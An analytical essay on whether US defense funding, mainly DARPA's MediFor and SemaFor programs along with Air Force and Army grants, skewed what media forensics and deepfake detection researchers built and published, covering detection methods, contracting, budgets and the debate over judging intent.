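# Military funding and the direction of AI media forensics research

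## Media forensics and the defense agencies that pay for it

Media forensics is the work of establishing whether a photograph, video, recording or text is authentic, whether someone has altered it, and whether a machine produced it. Fiscus, Guan and colleagues treat it as a practice as well as a science in *2018 MediFor Challenge*, and both university laboratories and police examiners do it. A generator is a model or tool that produces synthetic media. A detector scores how likely a piece of media is to be synthetic or altered. Attribution means inferring which person, organization or generator the media came from, and characterization means judging whether whoever falsified it had malicious intent. Provenance, a separate approach, relies on a record, often cryptographic, that travels with a file and documents its origin and edits. Forensic methods matter most where no such record survives.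 This is common because social networks routinely delete the metadata of uploaded files, as Verdoliva notes in *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020).

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has funded much of the best-known US media forensics research since 2016. Its Media Forensics program (MediFor) covered images and video from 2016 to 2020. Its successor, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), added audio and text and closed in September 2024. A sponsor of that size can steer a field, intentionally or not. Judging whether DARPA did so requires some knowledge of what forensic researchers look for and how the Pentagon buys research.

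### What a forensic examiner looks for

MediFor's managers sorted the evidence into digital, physical and semantic integrity, and Verdoliva adopted the same scheme in surveying the field.

Digital integrity concerns statistical traces in the pixels, most of them invisible. Each step in making a picture with a camera leaves regularities in the data, and editing disturbs them. Sensor noise is the standard example. Filtering out the visible scene leaves a faint residue whose character differs from one camera to another. If someone has pasted in a figure from another photograph, the noise inside the figure's outline may not match the noise around it. Noise strength alone is a poor guide, so better methods extract many features of the residue and search for regions that do not fit. JPEG compression also leaves a trace. It processes a picture in small square blocks, and slight discontinuities along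 the block edges form a grid. An object cut from one JPEG and pasted into another keeps its old grid, which typically does not line up with the new one.

Physical traces are violations of how light and matter behave. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024), a guide to spotting such errors, gives the example of a runner whose legs cast shadows in different directions, which is suspect because shadows from the sun should run parallel. Matt Turek, who managed MediFor in its later years, said in GovCIO Media's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI* that a moving boat should leave the wake a real boat would. By 2020 Verdoliva judged that sophisticated manipulations increasingly avoided physical errors and that pixel-level methods were far more common. Physical checks are also hard to automate. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts* (2026)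 pairs each type of physical error with a shortcut that a model could exploit instead. For a wrongly angled shadow, the shortcut is the boundary left where the editor transferred the shadow, so a model could score well without learning anything about light.

Semantic traces are errors of meaning. The example on the program page for DARPA's *SemaFor* is a computer-generated face with mismatched earrings. Every pixel may be plausible, but the picture is odd to anyone who knows how people wear earrings. The error can also lie between media. *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (Turek, 2019), a set of slides for prospective bidders, presents an invented news story about a "vast, violent group" protesting outside the US Capitol on a rainy spring day. The accompanying photo, video and audio support the word "protest" but not "violent", and in the audio a speaker welcomes the crowd on a beautiful spring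 day.

The same story illustrates the other two tasks. Attribution fails because the named reporter covers technology and the vocabulary suggests a different author. The story is characterized as malicious because it contains many inconsistencies, uses the word "violent" without support, and falsely claims to come from a credible news agency. This inference is the weakest of the three, because a careless but honest reporter can also get the weather wrong, and contradictions alone don't show whether the errors were intentional.

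DARPA argued for semantic traces on the grounds that a forger has to get every detail right, while a defender needs to find only one mistake or a few. DARPA's *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) describes sensor noise, by contrast, as relatively easy for a skilled adversary to mask. The defender's advantage is real, but software that misreads a photograph will report a contradiction that is not there, a problem Turek acknowledged by asking bidders to deal with it. The argument also assumes a skilled adversary. That is natural for a defense agency, but a school dealing with a pupil's fake of a classmate might reasonably care more about cheap tools that catch unskilled forgers.

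A detector's performance is described by its detection rate, the share of fakes it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of authentic items it wrongly flags. Neither rate is very informative on its own. Suppose a newsroom screens 10,000 pictures, 100 of them fake, with a detector that has an 80 percent detection rate and a 10 percent false alarm rate. The detector flags 80 fakes and 990 authentic pictures, so more than nine in ten of its alarms are wrong.

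### How the Pentagon commissions research

DARPA has no laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), about 100 program managers oversee a budget of roughly $3 billion a year and pay others to do the work. In fiscal 2020, companies performed 62 percent of that work, universities 18 percent and foreign entities 1 percent.

The program manager is the central figure at DARPA. Managers generally serve three to five years, create their own programs, and choose and terminate projects, with the agreement of the agency's leadership. They may consult peer reviewers but don't have to. Their counterparts at the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of American computer science, generally inherit existing programs, must convene review panels, and select projects mostly by the panels' rankings. One person's idea of the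 problem therefore counts for much more at DARPA. David Doermann, the computer scientist who founded MediFor, described the job in *Integrating Science with Service* (2018), an article from UMIACS, the University of Maryland institute where he had worked for two decades. He recalled that new managers receive a badge showing their leaving date and get to take their own vision of a problem to people who can solve it, with "a big checkbook".

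Researchers see that vision in a solicitation, the public call that specifies what the agency will pay for. DARPA usually issues a Broad Agency Announcement, which it describes as a way to advertise research interests and selection criteria to anyone able to do the work. A large program divides the work into technical areas, and bidders write a proposal for one of them. The winners are called performers. Purdue University's *Media Forensics Integrity Analytics* describes one MediFor team that included seven universities, two of them in Italy and one in Brazil. DARPA also awards some money without open competition. In August 2016, it planned to pay the company Fourandsix Technologies about $500,000 directly for its Izitru forensic software, including the source code, according to a notice in SAM Daily (2016).

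DARPA said in 2016 that it makes most of its awards through the military services, which also help move the technology to military users. In a list of contracts for fiscal 2015, DARPA recorded the "agent" for each one, including the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Army Research Office. DARPA's own contracting office signs the remaining awards, such as a SemaFor contract of 7 August 2020 with the company Systems & Technology Research, listed in SAM Daily's *HR001120C0129 Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2024).

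This arrangement can mislead anyone who counts funders from the acknowledgments in papers. *FaceForensics* (2018), a dataset of manipulated face videos, acknowledges both the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA under a single agreement number. Counting them as two independent sponsors doubles the apparent military interest, while taking the number as a sign of Air Force research credits the wrong agency with choosing the topic.

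DARPA typically funds an idea for a fixed term of three to five years, long enough to learn whether it is feasible, and managers measure progress against milestones they set before the start. The results should then be handed over to a user, a step called transition. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority. The agency defined and tracked it so inconsistently that the auditors could not reliably report transition results for the 150 programs completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014. In the ten programs they examined closely, the factors that mattered most for successful transition were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to an area of sustained DARPA interest. Both were generally visible when a program began.

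Future users can shape a program before any research begins. DARPA told bidders for its SemaFor program that the intended users were primarily the intelligence community, parts of the Defense Department and law enforcement, and possibly social media platforms.

### MediFor and SemaFor in outline

Media forensics had methods, venues and specialists before DARPA began either program. Research on multimedia forensics had been under way for at least 15 years when Verdoliva surveyed it in 2020. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, date the field's dedicated journal to 2006 and its workshop series to 2009.

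DARPA entered the field for military reasons. Governments had once relied on pictures from their own collection systems, which they could trust, but DARPA argued that phones and digital cameras had changed that. Doermann traced MediFor to the growing volume of images and video from terrorist organizations, which officials needed to verify. In the best-known example of doctoring at the time, Iran released an altered photograph of a missile test in 2008, and it ran on American front pages before anyone exposed it (Route Fifty, *DARPA wants better detection of doctored images*, 2015). Analysts had few commercial tools and relied on personal experience, a process DARPA called "more art than science".

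DARPA posted the MediFor solicitation on 29 September 2015, with proposals due on 24 November, according to HigherGov's *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015). Work began in 2016. When Doermann left in July 2018, 13 organizations were working on the program and had produced more than 100 algorithms. Turek then ran the program and designed its successor, SemaFor. DARPA posted the SemaFor solicitation on 23 August 2019 and took proposals until 21 November. The plan had three phases, of 18, 18 and 12 months, and four technical areas covering building, integrating, testing and attacking the detectors.

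In *Uncovering the Who, Why, and How Behind Manipulated Media* (2019), DARPA justified its new SemaFor program by arguing that purely statistical methods could not keep up with generators. It awarded the first contracts in 2020. By March 2024, DARPA (2024) described SemaFor as in its final phase and launched an open catalog of tools and a public detection contest to pass on the results. The program ended in September 2024 (DARPA, *Furthering deepfake defenses*, 2025), after running for close to the planned 48 months.

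### Three questions and the meaning of skew

Did defense priorities skew what researchers built and published? Did they also affect which findings reached the people who make generators, who can remove the clues a detector relies on once those clues are published?

Skew here means a difference between the research that defense money produced and the research that would probably have been done without it. If most DARPA-funded papers dealt with face-swaps of politicians, that would show concentration but would not be enough to show skew, since the same researchers might have chosen face-swaps anyway. Skew is not necessarily a fault, because money that draws people to a neglected problem also skews a field. Some of the work on semantic errors may be an example.

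Nobody can observe how media forensics would have developed between 2016 and 2024 without DARPA, and the available substitutes for that comparison are poor. One difficulty is that some papers had several sponsors, and there is no way to determine how much of a paper's idea is due to each. *FaceForensics* had support from Google, the AI Foundation and a fellowship in Munich as well as DARPA. *ID-Reveal* (2020), a method for checking whether a face in a video moves like the person it supposedly shows, had funding from DARPA, Google and the Italian research ministry.

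Another difficulty is that the field has few specialists. Ten people wrote Barni and colleagues' history of the field, and four of them (Barni, Delp, Memon and Rocha) were investigators on the Purdue team. A fifth, Verdoliva, works at the University of Naples Federico II, where the image-processing group ran projects under both programs, according to GRIP's *DISCOVER*. Several of these people had careers in forensics long before the programs, so they would probably have done some forensic work anyway, and it is hard to find a comparable group of experts whom DARPA never paid.

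In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) classified 438 detection papers from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 71 percent concerned face-swap or talking-head video of public figures, while the harms that grew were fake intimate images and cloned voices. A sponsor worried about propaganda might well produce this pattern, but Raza attributes it to inherited benchmarks, the legal and ethical obstacles to collecting intimate material, and the attention that political fakes attract.

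Those causes cannot be fully separated from defense money either. FaceForensics++, one of the benchmarks Raza blames, is the successor to *FaceForensics*, which DARPA partly funded. If a dataset that DARPA helped pay for shapes the work of researchers who never applied to DARPA, those researchers are not an independent comparison group, and simply comparing them with funded researchers will understate any effect of the funding.

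The evidence is stronger on some of the three questions than on others. On what researchers built, solicitations and budgets record what DARPA wanted and was willing to spend, while the armed services' contracts and purchases record what military users thought worth having. Evaluations are also relevant, because performers tend to work toward whatever the sponsor measures. On publication, the evidence is the papers themselves, the rules on release, and any gaps between what a program produced and what became public. Findings can be traced to generators only in individual cases, where a later generator or evasion method cites a particular detector. Comparison with civilian-funded research comes closest to showing what the field would have done without military funding, though timing can undermine it. *Fit for Purpose* (2025), a detection study on a National Science Foundation grant, and *Why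 Fake* (2026), on a European Commission one, both appeared after SemaFor had closed, when its tools and data were already in circulation. Studies of military funding in other sciences can indicate which effects to expect, but they cannot establish that any occurred in media forensics.

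## What DARPA asked researchers to build

DARPA is open about trying to steer research. Matt Turek, by then deputy director of the agency's Information Innovation Office, told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in March 2024 that the Defense Department's needs may differ from those of industry and universities. He said DARPA sometimes pays to start a research community or to "balance" existing ones (CSIS transcript, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024). Unlike the National Science Foundation, DARPA starts with a gap it sees in the military's technical abilities, builds a program around particular problems, and pays people to solve them. The MediFor and SemaFor solicitations show which gaps it saw in media forensics.

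### MediFor and the single integrity score

DARPA announced MediFor in September 2015 to "level the playing field", which it thought favored the person altering an image, according to the notice on HigherGov. DARPA's program page, *Media Forensics*, describes existing tools as easily broken, unable to handle large volumes and limited to parts of the job, with no platform that ran a complete analysis automatically. DARPA was therefore asking for a system that combined tools more than for a better test of any one kind of forgery.

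Most of the forgeries DARPA had in mind were made by hand. Turek told CSIS that some of the motivation came from what people could do with Photoshop. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network learns to make fakes by competing against another that tries to spot them, were a year old at the time.

MediFor asked researchers to look for evidence at three levels of integrity (digital, physical and semantic) and to combine what they found. GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media* describes detection algorithms, which look for signs of manipulation, and fusion algorithms, which merge the detectors' results into one quantitative measure of integrity. Turek wanted a number because software can sort and filter by it. An analyst with 50,000 pictures from captured phones cannot study the noise in each one, but can start with the lowest scores.

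A single score, however, doesn't separate harmless alterations, such as a newspaper cropping and brightening a photograph, from misleading ones, such as a government adding a missile. DARPA came to recognize this problem, and its plans for fiscal 2018, set out in *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), included methods for judging whether a manipulation made an item unsuitable for its intended use. For fiscal 2019 it wanted measures of integrity suited to particular government users and missions. The budget document also states the program's purpose more directly than the public notice does. MediFor was to establish whether media, including pictures found online and pictures that US forces had captured, could be trusted "for military and intelligence purposes", and the results were to go to operational commands and the intelligence community.

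### SemaFor and the argument from meaning

The public notice for SemaFor, the program Turek designed, used two claims about the technology to support the idea that one mistake can expose a forger. According to the notice, an adversary could often fool statistical detectors with a little more data, computing power or work on algorithms. Generators learned purely from data and were prone to errors of meaning.

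Turek's slides for bidders described existing detection methods as statistical, narrow or both, and DARPA was asking the field to move past them. The examples included a system from ASVspoof, a benchmark for detecting fake speech, and GLTR, a tool that colors each word of a text by how predictable it is, because machine-written text tends to use more predictable words. The third example was a network for finding noise fingerprints, which the University of Southern California and the University of Naples had built with recent DARPA funding under MediFor.

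False alarms take away much of the defender's advantage. If a system runs 20 independent checks that each wrongly flag 1 percent of authentic stories, about 18 percent of authentic stories will set off at least one check. Requiring two alarms before flagging a story cuts the false alarm rate to under 2 percent, but it also helps the forger, who no longer has to get every detail right. If a fake contains two errors and the system has a 60 percent chance of catching each, it flags 84 percent of such fakes when one alarm is enough and 36 percent when it needs two, leaving aside false alarms.

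The argument also depended on generators continuing to make mistakes. Mismatched earrings were a fault of the GANs of 2018 and 2019, and a better generator removes such faults without any effort by the forger. DARPA partly allowed for this in its answers to bidders' questions. It asked how bidders would update their semantic knowledge as falsification improved, and it was particularly interested in inconsistencies that an adversary could fix only with much more data, computing power or algorithmic work.

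Turek gave CSIS another reason for the program's design. If nearly everyone uses generators, knowing that an item was generated is not very useful, but knowing where it came from and why someone made it still is. He said this in hindsight, but attribution and characterization were in the program from the beginning.

DARPA's guidance to bidders left some room for older methods. It said that SemaFor "primarily" sought to move beyond low-level fingerprints. DARPA also accepted evidence from outside the content, such as a link in a supposed CNN clip to a site CNN does not own, or traces of conversion between television standards. Turek listed the ability to identify "unique source fingerprints" among the program's goals and kept single-medium manipulation detection in the planned system. ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA Posts Presolicitation Notice for Semantic Media Detection Concepts* (2019), a report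 for contractors, described a stricter rule, under which DARPA would not accept proposals using sensor noise patterns or fingerprint technologies.

A total ban on fingerprints is hard to reconcile with that list. The announcement may have barred only proposals that relied on sensor noise alone, which would fit both accounts. Even under that narrower rule, a laboratory that specialized in noise patterns had good reason in autumn 2019 to describe its work in terms of meaning.

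### Four technical areas

SemaFor's technical areas divided the work as follows.

| Technical area | What bidders were to provide | Awards planned |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection, attribution, characterization | Algorithms that score media on all three tasks and supply evidence for the scores | Several |
| 2. Explanation and integration | One system that merges the scores, explains them and ranks media for review | One |
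| 3. Evaluation | Test data, measures, human baselines and regular tests | One |
| 4. Challenge curation | Up-to-date falsification techniques and models of likely threats | Several |

DARPA told bidders that strong proposals for the first area would handle every type of media and all three tasks. When one bidder asked whether a proposal could cover text, images and video but not audio, the agency repeated this preference. A laboratory that worked only on speech therefore had a strong incentive to join a larger team. Teams had to find their own training data and send people to week-long "hackathons".

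For the second area, Turek wanted evidence that a bidder had already moved DARPA technology into operational use in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. That condition favors established defense contractors, and Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories won the lead role. *DARPA Names Research Teams to Develop Manipulated Media Detection Tools* (Edwards, 2021) lists the leaders of the four detection teams as the software company Kitware, the research institute SRI International, Purdue University and the University of California, Berkeley.

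Turek also barred the evaluator from building detectors or the integrated system. No institution could win awards for both detectors and the integrated system, although a company could lead in one area and work as a subcontractor in the other. Organizations in the fourth area, which supplied the falsifications, could also build detectors if they had a plan for managing the conflict of interest.

Under that fourth area, DARPA paid for falsification as well as detection. Its performers were to deliver new challenges from the fourth month and at least every six months afterwards, according to passages of the announcement in Hot Air's *U.S. military looking to fight #fakenews* (2019). They would collect publicly known state-of-the-art techniques and help the evaluator make new fakes where existing ones were not enough. This is an ordinary way to test a defense, since a detector exposed only to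 last year's fakes will probably fail on this year's. It also meant that DARPA paid some performers to know exactly which fakes were hard to detect.

### From news stories to missile claims

DARPA planned to move from single items to groups, and from general news to military subjects. Turek's schedule began with news articles, followed by social media posts and then "technical propaganda", for which the example was a nation state's missile propaganda. Turek defined the underlying category, technical information, as any story, post or article describing a technical capability, such as a new ballistic missile. From the second phase, the systems also had to judge collections of several items about one event, published within hours or days of each other. A report might look sound on its own but conflict with others in the collection.

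The early tests were meant to resemble the mix of material an analyst receives. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. unleashes military to fight fake news and disinformation* (2019) reported a planned test on 250,000 news articles and 250,000 social media posts, including 5,000 fakes (1% of the total). In the passages that Hot Air quoted, DARPA wanted the material to cover local, national and international events, especially those where falsification could do serious damage, and required every item to combine at least two types of media.

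Including missile claims is the most clearly military choice in the plan. A civilian agency might well have started with news stories and social posts, and DARPA's reasoning about those would suit a newspaper or an election office. But a civilian agency seems less likely to have made foreign weapons announcements a separate stage. If SemaFor money skewed what researchers built, technical propaganda is one of the first places to look for evidence.

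### Users, language and omissions

Law enforcement was the main addition to MediFor's users. Turek wanted the integrated system to rank media differently for each class of user, so a police detective and an intelligence analyst might see different items at the top of the list.

The program worked in English, and DARPA said only that other languages might interest the eventual users. That choice is odd for a program aimed at foreign propaganda, much of which circulates in other languages. Turek did ask for algorithms that could handle multiple cultures and contexts. English may have been the practical choice because it had the most training data and tools. It also meant that researchers would develop the system largely on the kind of news and social media that Americans read and write, which matters to the dispute over intent below.

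The notice, the slides and the answers to bidders do not mention fake sexual images of private people. The closest they come is a slide on threats to "key individuals and organizations", where Turek listed possible subjects for forgeries, such as substance abuse, foreign contacts, compromising events and financial inconsistencies. Much of that list matches what investigators ask about when they vet someone for a US security clearance. The slide describes how an adversary might discredit an official and has little to do with a pupil whose classmates share a fake nude.

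Fraud was a minor part of DARPA's request. Turek's timeline of progress in generators included fake rental ads, dating profiles and résumés, and one bidder asked about live alerts for faked phone and video calls. DARPA replied that its partners would probably be interested in near-real-time capabilities. None of these became a stage in the plan. Test items also had to combine two media, which made fraud harder to include because a cloned voice on the telephone or an image with no caption is a single medium.

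Provenance records are absent as well. MediFor did fund a different kind of provenance work, in which Purdue University's team aimed to recover the "evolutionary history" of images by working out from the files themselves which picture came from which. The difference is probably due to the intended users, since records of origin depend on cooperation from camera makers, editors and platforms, which an analyst looking at an enemy's video cannot count on.

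These omissions are fairly natural given DARPA's defense mission, and the agency had no duty to cover every harm. They would distort the field only if DARPA's money drew researchers away from the omitted problems, or if other funders assumed that DARPA was covering them.

### What the programs cost

DARPA's February 2018 budget justification lists $19.1 million for MediFor in fiscal 2017, $28.9 million for fiscal 2018 and a request for $23.0 million for fiscal 2019. Only the 2017 figure was settled by then. DARPA attributed the lower 2019 request to development winding down and a shift toward testing how useful the techniques would be to their future users.

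DARPA funded MediFor as applied research, under a budget heading called Tactical Technology that also covered guided projectiles to protect ships. Within that heading, MediFor belonged to a project on analyzing information. In fiscal 2018 it was the largest of the project's eight programs, with 19 percent of the funds.

Two other figures are given for MediFor, $4.4 million and $68 million over two years, and neither fits the budget. The smaller one is probably a single award, since it is far below MediFor's budget for any one year and close to the $4.85 million that SAM Daily gives for one company's contract under SemaFor. The larger one is too high for the two years it is supposed to cover. The better number is $48.0 million, the total for fiscal 2017 and 2018, and even 2018 and 2019 come to only $51.9 million. All three years together come to $71.0 million, so $68 million is plausible for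 a longer period, or for a total that includes related work outside the program.

DARPA intended to spend some of the money on existing products. In the Fourandsix purchase, it wanted unlimited government rights in the software, according to SAM Daily's *DARPA-SN-16-63 Fourandsix Sole Source Announcement* (2016).

SemaFor's costs are harder to add up. ExecutiveBiz's *SRI International Selected to Participate in DARPA's Semantic Forensics Research Project* puts SRI's contract at up to $11 million over four years. The $4.85 million for Systems & Technology Research brings the possible total for those two organizations to nearly $16 million, and at least four others led teams. DARPA told bidders that it would not disclose how it divided the money among the technical areas, so outsiders could not compare its spending on detecting fakes with its spending on judging intent. DARPA signed the Systems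 & Technology Research contract in August 2020, but the notice did not appear in SAM Daily until December 2024, after the program had ended.

### Who decides what is malicious

The characterization task drew more public criticism than any other part of SemaFor. For the program's purposes, Turek defined malicious intent as falsifying media "to create a negative real-world reaction". His example was a story that someone had altered to make it more polarizing and more likely to go viral.

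As a safeguard, the definition covers only falsified items, so it excludes true stories that make people angry. But it also depends on the reaction the forger wanted, which is difficult to infer from the item itself, and it does not specify who decides whether a reaction is negative. It could also cover satire, since satirists fake pictures of politicians to make people think worse of them.

The safeguard is even weaker for text. Whether someone changed a photograph's pixels is a factual question, but a false or slanted post may contain no alteration at all. In reply to a question that gave trolls as an example, DARPA confirmed that falsified material made by hand was in scope. It also welcomed methods that compare a speech with what other sources suggest the speaker would say. Such a method needs a model of how a particular person talks, and it may flag people who have changed their minds.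 As a baseline for ranking items by malice, Turek offered sentiment analysis, an existing technique in which software judges whether a text is positive or negative in tone.

The criticism came from several political directions. World Socialist Web Site's *US Defense Department prepares for mass internet censorship* (2019) argued that the Pentagon wanted to find and shut down whatever it considered adversarial disinformation anywhere on the internet. Hot Air, a conservative site, asked whether a government program should help people decide what is real when the government has its own agenda. ZNetwork's *The Pentagon Wants More Control Over the News*, a reprinted column by the journalist Matt Taibbi, recalled LifeLog, an earlier DARPA project to record nearly everything a person says, sees or does. Among fact-checkers, Poynter's *3 questions about a military anti-disinformation project* pointed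 to Egypt, where the authorities jail journalists under a law against false news, and urged reporters to ask how the system could be "weaponized".

Some of this went beyond the evidence. The notice, the slides and the answers to bidders contain no request for anything that removes or blocks content, and World Socialist Web Site acknowledged that the solicitation gave no details of how the Pentagon would act on what it found. According to Route Fifty's *DARPA's disinformation detector* (2019), DARPA placed controls on unclassified technical details of the program but exempted the basic algorithms unless someone trained them for a specific government purpose, whereas the site believed the algorithms would be top secret. Poynter also pointed out that platforms were unlikely to give the Defense Department control of their products, which counts against the idea that the Pentagon could control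 content across the whole internet.

DARPA said the software would support human judgment, not replace it. The system was to rank falsified media for human review, and DARPA (2019) promised technologies that would assemble the evidence behind each result so that analysts could see the reasons for it. GovCIO Media reported that Turek compared the tools to spam filtering and said society also needed policy measures and a public that is appropriately skeptical of media.

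This answers the charge of automatic censorship but does less to address the worry about labeling. An analyst with half a million items will hardly ever look at the bottom of the ranking, so how the software ranked items for malice would largely determine which ones received attention. Police forces were among the intended users, the material was in English, and the test stories included local events, so an American's post could end up near the top. The documents for bidders include no way for the person who wrote it to contest the ranking. Jennifer Grygiel, a communications scholar at Syracuse University, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "a huge gap" in legislative oversight. That seems the most serious form of the objection, because it applies even if DARPA was sincere. Congress could have closed such a gap, but a research agency cannot do so through a solicitation.

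According to CSIS, by 2024 Turek had described intent as "super difficult to define" and probably the program's hardest problem, though he reported some progress toward a taxonomy of malicious uses. His account suggests that the automated judgments of malice DARPA hoped for and its critics feared were not close to working when the program ended.

### What the office has sought since 2024

DARPA has since relied on broader calls for proposals. In March 2024 Turek named four areas of work for the Information Innovation Office: capable AI, confidence in the information domain, secure and resilient systems, and cyber tools for defense and attack. The second included tools for understanding manipulated media. Sweetspot's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* lists a general call, HR001125S0002, that kept confidence in the information domain as one of four focus areas. Researchers answering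 such a call propose their own projects within a wide field, without assigned material, a shared test or a sequence of phases.

In its next general call, HR001126S0001, DARPA encouraged shorter projects and asked for ways to build technical communities that reach beyond the usual defense contractors. It excluded work that a bidder had already finished or that a government agency had already agreed to fund. Program managers still choose which proposals to fund, but a researcher with an idea about cloned voices, for example, no longer has to fit it into a plan about news articles and missile claims. DARPA therefore has less control over the choice of topic than it had under SemaFor. The call also has no dedicated teams, which gives specialists less reason to stay in the field.

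The office's other aim has been to get others to help fund defenses against synthetic media. Turek told CSIS that the US government could not be the only funder and that DARPA wanted a commercial industry to grow. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake* reported that DARPA gave the company Aptima an award in 2025 to bring the technology to market. According to DARPA, it also handed its open detection contest to the Digital Safety Research Institute, which will award research grants at academic conferences.

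### From a solicitation to the research

A solicitation is good evidence of what DARPA wanted and what bidders had to promise, and it clearly affected their wording. Purdue University's page for MediFor and GRIP's page for its SemaFor project, DISCOVER, both state that the Defense Department "would like to be able to extract knowledge from" media. GRIP lists DISCOVER's aims as tools to determine the integrity, semantic consistency, source and intent of media, which nearly matches SemaFor's list of tasks. But researchers routinely describe projects in the sponsor's terms, and GRIP could have used this wording while continuing its existing work on noise patterns.

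Programs also change after the call for proposals goes out. DARPA amended the MediFor solicitation within weeks to add language for one technical area. By February 2018 it planned to extend MediFor's methods to synthetic media from GANs, which had become far more convincing since 2015. In this case the research field influenced DARPA, which the 2015 solicitation alone does not show.

The field's output fits SemaFor's request rather poorly. SemaFor asked for news stories, social posts and weapons claims, each combining at least two media, but face-swaps and talking heads dominate Raza's count of detection papers. MediFor, which focused on images and video, is a likelier source of that pattern than SemaFor. Still, the poor fit counts against the idea that the whole field simply did what DARPA asked. Raza's count combines researchers DARPA funded with many it did not, so it cannot show whether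 the funded ones followed the solicitation more closely.

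## What the armed services funded and bought

The best evidence of whether military users wanted the results of media forensics research is how the armed services spent their own money. Solicitations record only what a research agency hoped to get. The services have managed media forensics contracts for DARPA, funded their own research, and bought finished detectors. Managing contracts produces the most paperwork, but it is the weakest evidence of what a service wanted, because DARPA supplied both the idea and the money.

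### The Air Force as DARPA's contract manager

Much of DARPA's forensics money passed through the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate in Rome, New York. The two sponsors are easy to confuse in the final report that Purdue University filed on its MediFor work in 2022. The laboratory's name is on the cover, and a form in the report lists only the laboratory as the sponsoring agency. DARPA's role can be identified on that form from the budget code, 62303E, because the Pentagon ends DARPA's codes with an E.

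The agreement ran from May 2016 to April 2022, well past the end of MediFor, and covered two side projects. One dealt with satellite and radar images, which have an obvious military use. The other dealt with faked figures in scientific papers, including pictures of blots, a common laboratory test for proteins. The second project has no clear defense priority, which counts against the idea that the money only pulled researchers toward military subjects.

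In August 2024 the laboratory added $19.3 million to Lockheed Martin's contract for the prototype SemaFor system, the software that merges the detectors' results and ranks items for analysts. This more than doubled the contract's value, to $37.2 million according to Defense Daily. Lockheed Martin was to finish by 11 October 2026, two years after SemaFor closed.

The Air Force laboratory placed the order on DARPA's behalf, according to Military Aerospace's *Lockheed Martin to finish prototype system to detect and defeat disinformation* (2024), so the order is weak evidence that the Air Force wanted SemaFor for itself. The laboratory committed only $395,000 at signing, about 2 percent of the order's maximum value, and the government may never spend the rest. DARPA probably wanted a complete system to hand over and was prepared to pay for two more years of work. An intelligence agency or a military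 command may have asked for the system, which would be strong evidence of demand, but neither account names one.

The contract also shows part of a budget that DARPA declined to break down for bidders. Even before the 2024 order, Lockheed Martin's contract was worth about 60 percent more than the maximum for SRI, one of the four detection teams, so combining and explaining results was a large expense.

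### Camera fingerprints and the years before DARPA

The Air Force had funded image forensics for its own purposes a decade before MediFor. The best-documented case concerns camera sensor noise, a trace that DARPA later said a skilled adversary could mask relatively easily. Jessica Fridrich, an engineer at Binghamton University, held a grant from January 2006 to November 2008 from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the basic research arm of the Air Force Research Laboratory.

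In *Advanced Steganographic and Digital Forensic Methods*, Fridrich (2009) explained why the noise identifies a camera. The pixels on a sensor differ slightly in size and in the purity of their silicon, so they convert light into electric charge at slightly different rates. Under perfectly even light of intensity Y, a pixel records Y + YK, where K is a small number particular to that pixel. A pixel with a K of 0.01 always reads 1 percent too bright. The full grid of K values acts as the camera's fingerprint.

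An examiner estimates the fingerprint by averaging many pictures from one camera, which cancels random noise and leaves the fixed pattern. Fridrich's example used 120 images from a single Canon. Software then measures how closely the noise in a questioned picture correlates with the fingerprint. A strong match points to that camera, and a region without the pattern is probably a later insertion. Because the fingerprint multiplies the light, the method finds almost nothing in very dark areas. It also fails where overexposure has saturated the pixels.

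Fridrich's team tested the method on millions of images from 6,900 cameras of 150 models, and extended it to cropped, resized or printed pictures. They delivered code to the Air Force and the FBI, and the company PAR was building software for both. Fridrich justified the research partly by citing the military's reliance on digital images for reconnaissance and intelligence. But the method was first used in court in a Scottish child pornography case, where the question was whether one camera had taken a set of images. Binghamton University promoted the method for such prosecutions, in which defendants often argue that the pictures came from someone else's camera or do not show real children.

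This line of research probably began before the Air Force grant. The team's first journal article on identifying cameras from sensor noise came out in June 2006, only five months after the grant began, and Fridrich said two related patents had already been filed. The grant paid mostly for extending the method, testing it on a large scale and turning it into usable code.

A second Air Force project, at Polytechnic University in Brooklyn, ran from January 2005 to February 2007. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Some Advances in Digital-Image Forensics* summarizes its results. Nasir Memon and Husrev Sencar identified camera models from 34 statistical features with 83 to 97 percent accuracy, and they tried to identify individual cameras by the dust on their sensors. They also separated synthetic images from photographs with 93 percent average accuracy. MediFor began nine years after the project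 ended, and Memon later joined Purdue's MediFor team.

The Air Force supported at least some of the founding work in media forensics, so research from before 2016 isn't a military-free baseline for judging whether DARPA skewed the field. Comparing research before and after 2016 would measure only the effect of adding much more defense money.

### The Army's small detectors

The Army's best-known contribution is DefakeHop, a face-swap detector that its research laboratory developed with C.-C. Jay Kuo's group at the University of Southern California. The researchers designed it to be small, with 42,845 parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The winning entry in a large public detection contest used 432 million, about ten thousand times as many.

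It saves most of that by examining only small patches around each eye and the mouth, where fakes tend to show flaws (Chen, Rouhsedaghat and colleagues, 2021, *DefakeHop*). It takes its filters directly from the statistics of those patches, without the long cycle of error correction used to train a neural network. Small decision trees then score each patch, and the software averages the scores over the whole video.

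DefakeHop scored 90.6 percent AUC on the second version of Celeb-DF, a collection of realistic face-swaps. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random authentic item, so guessing scores 50 percent. Almost all the rival detectors scored below 65 percent.

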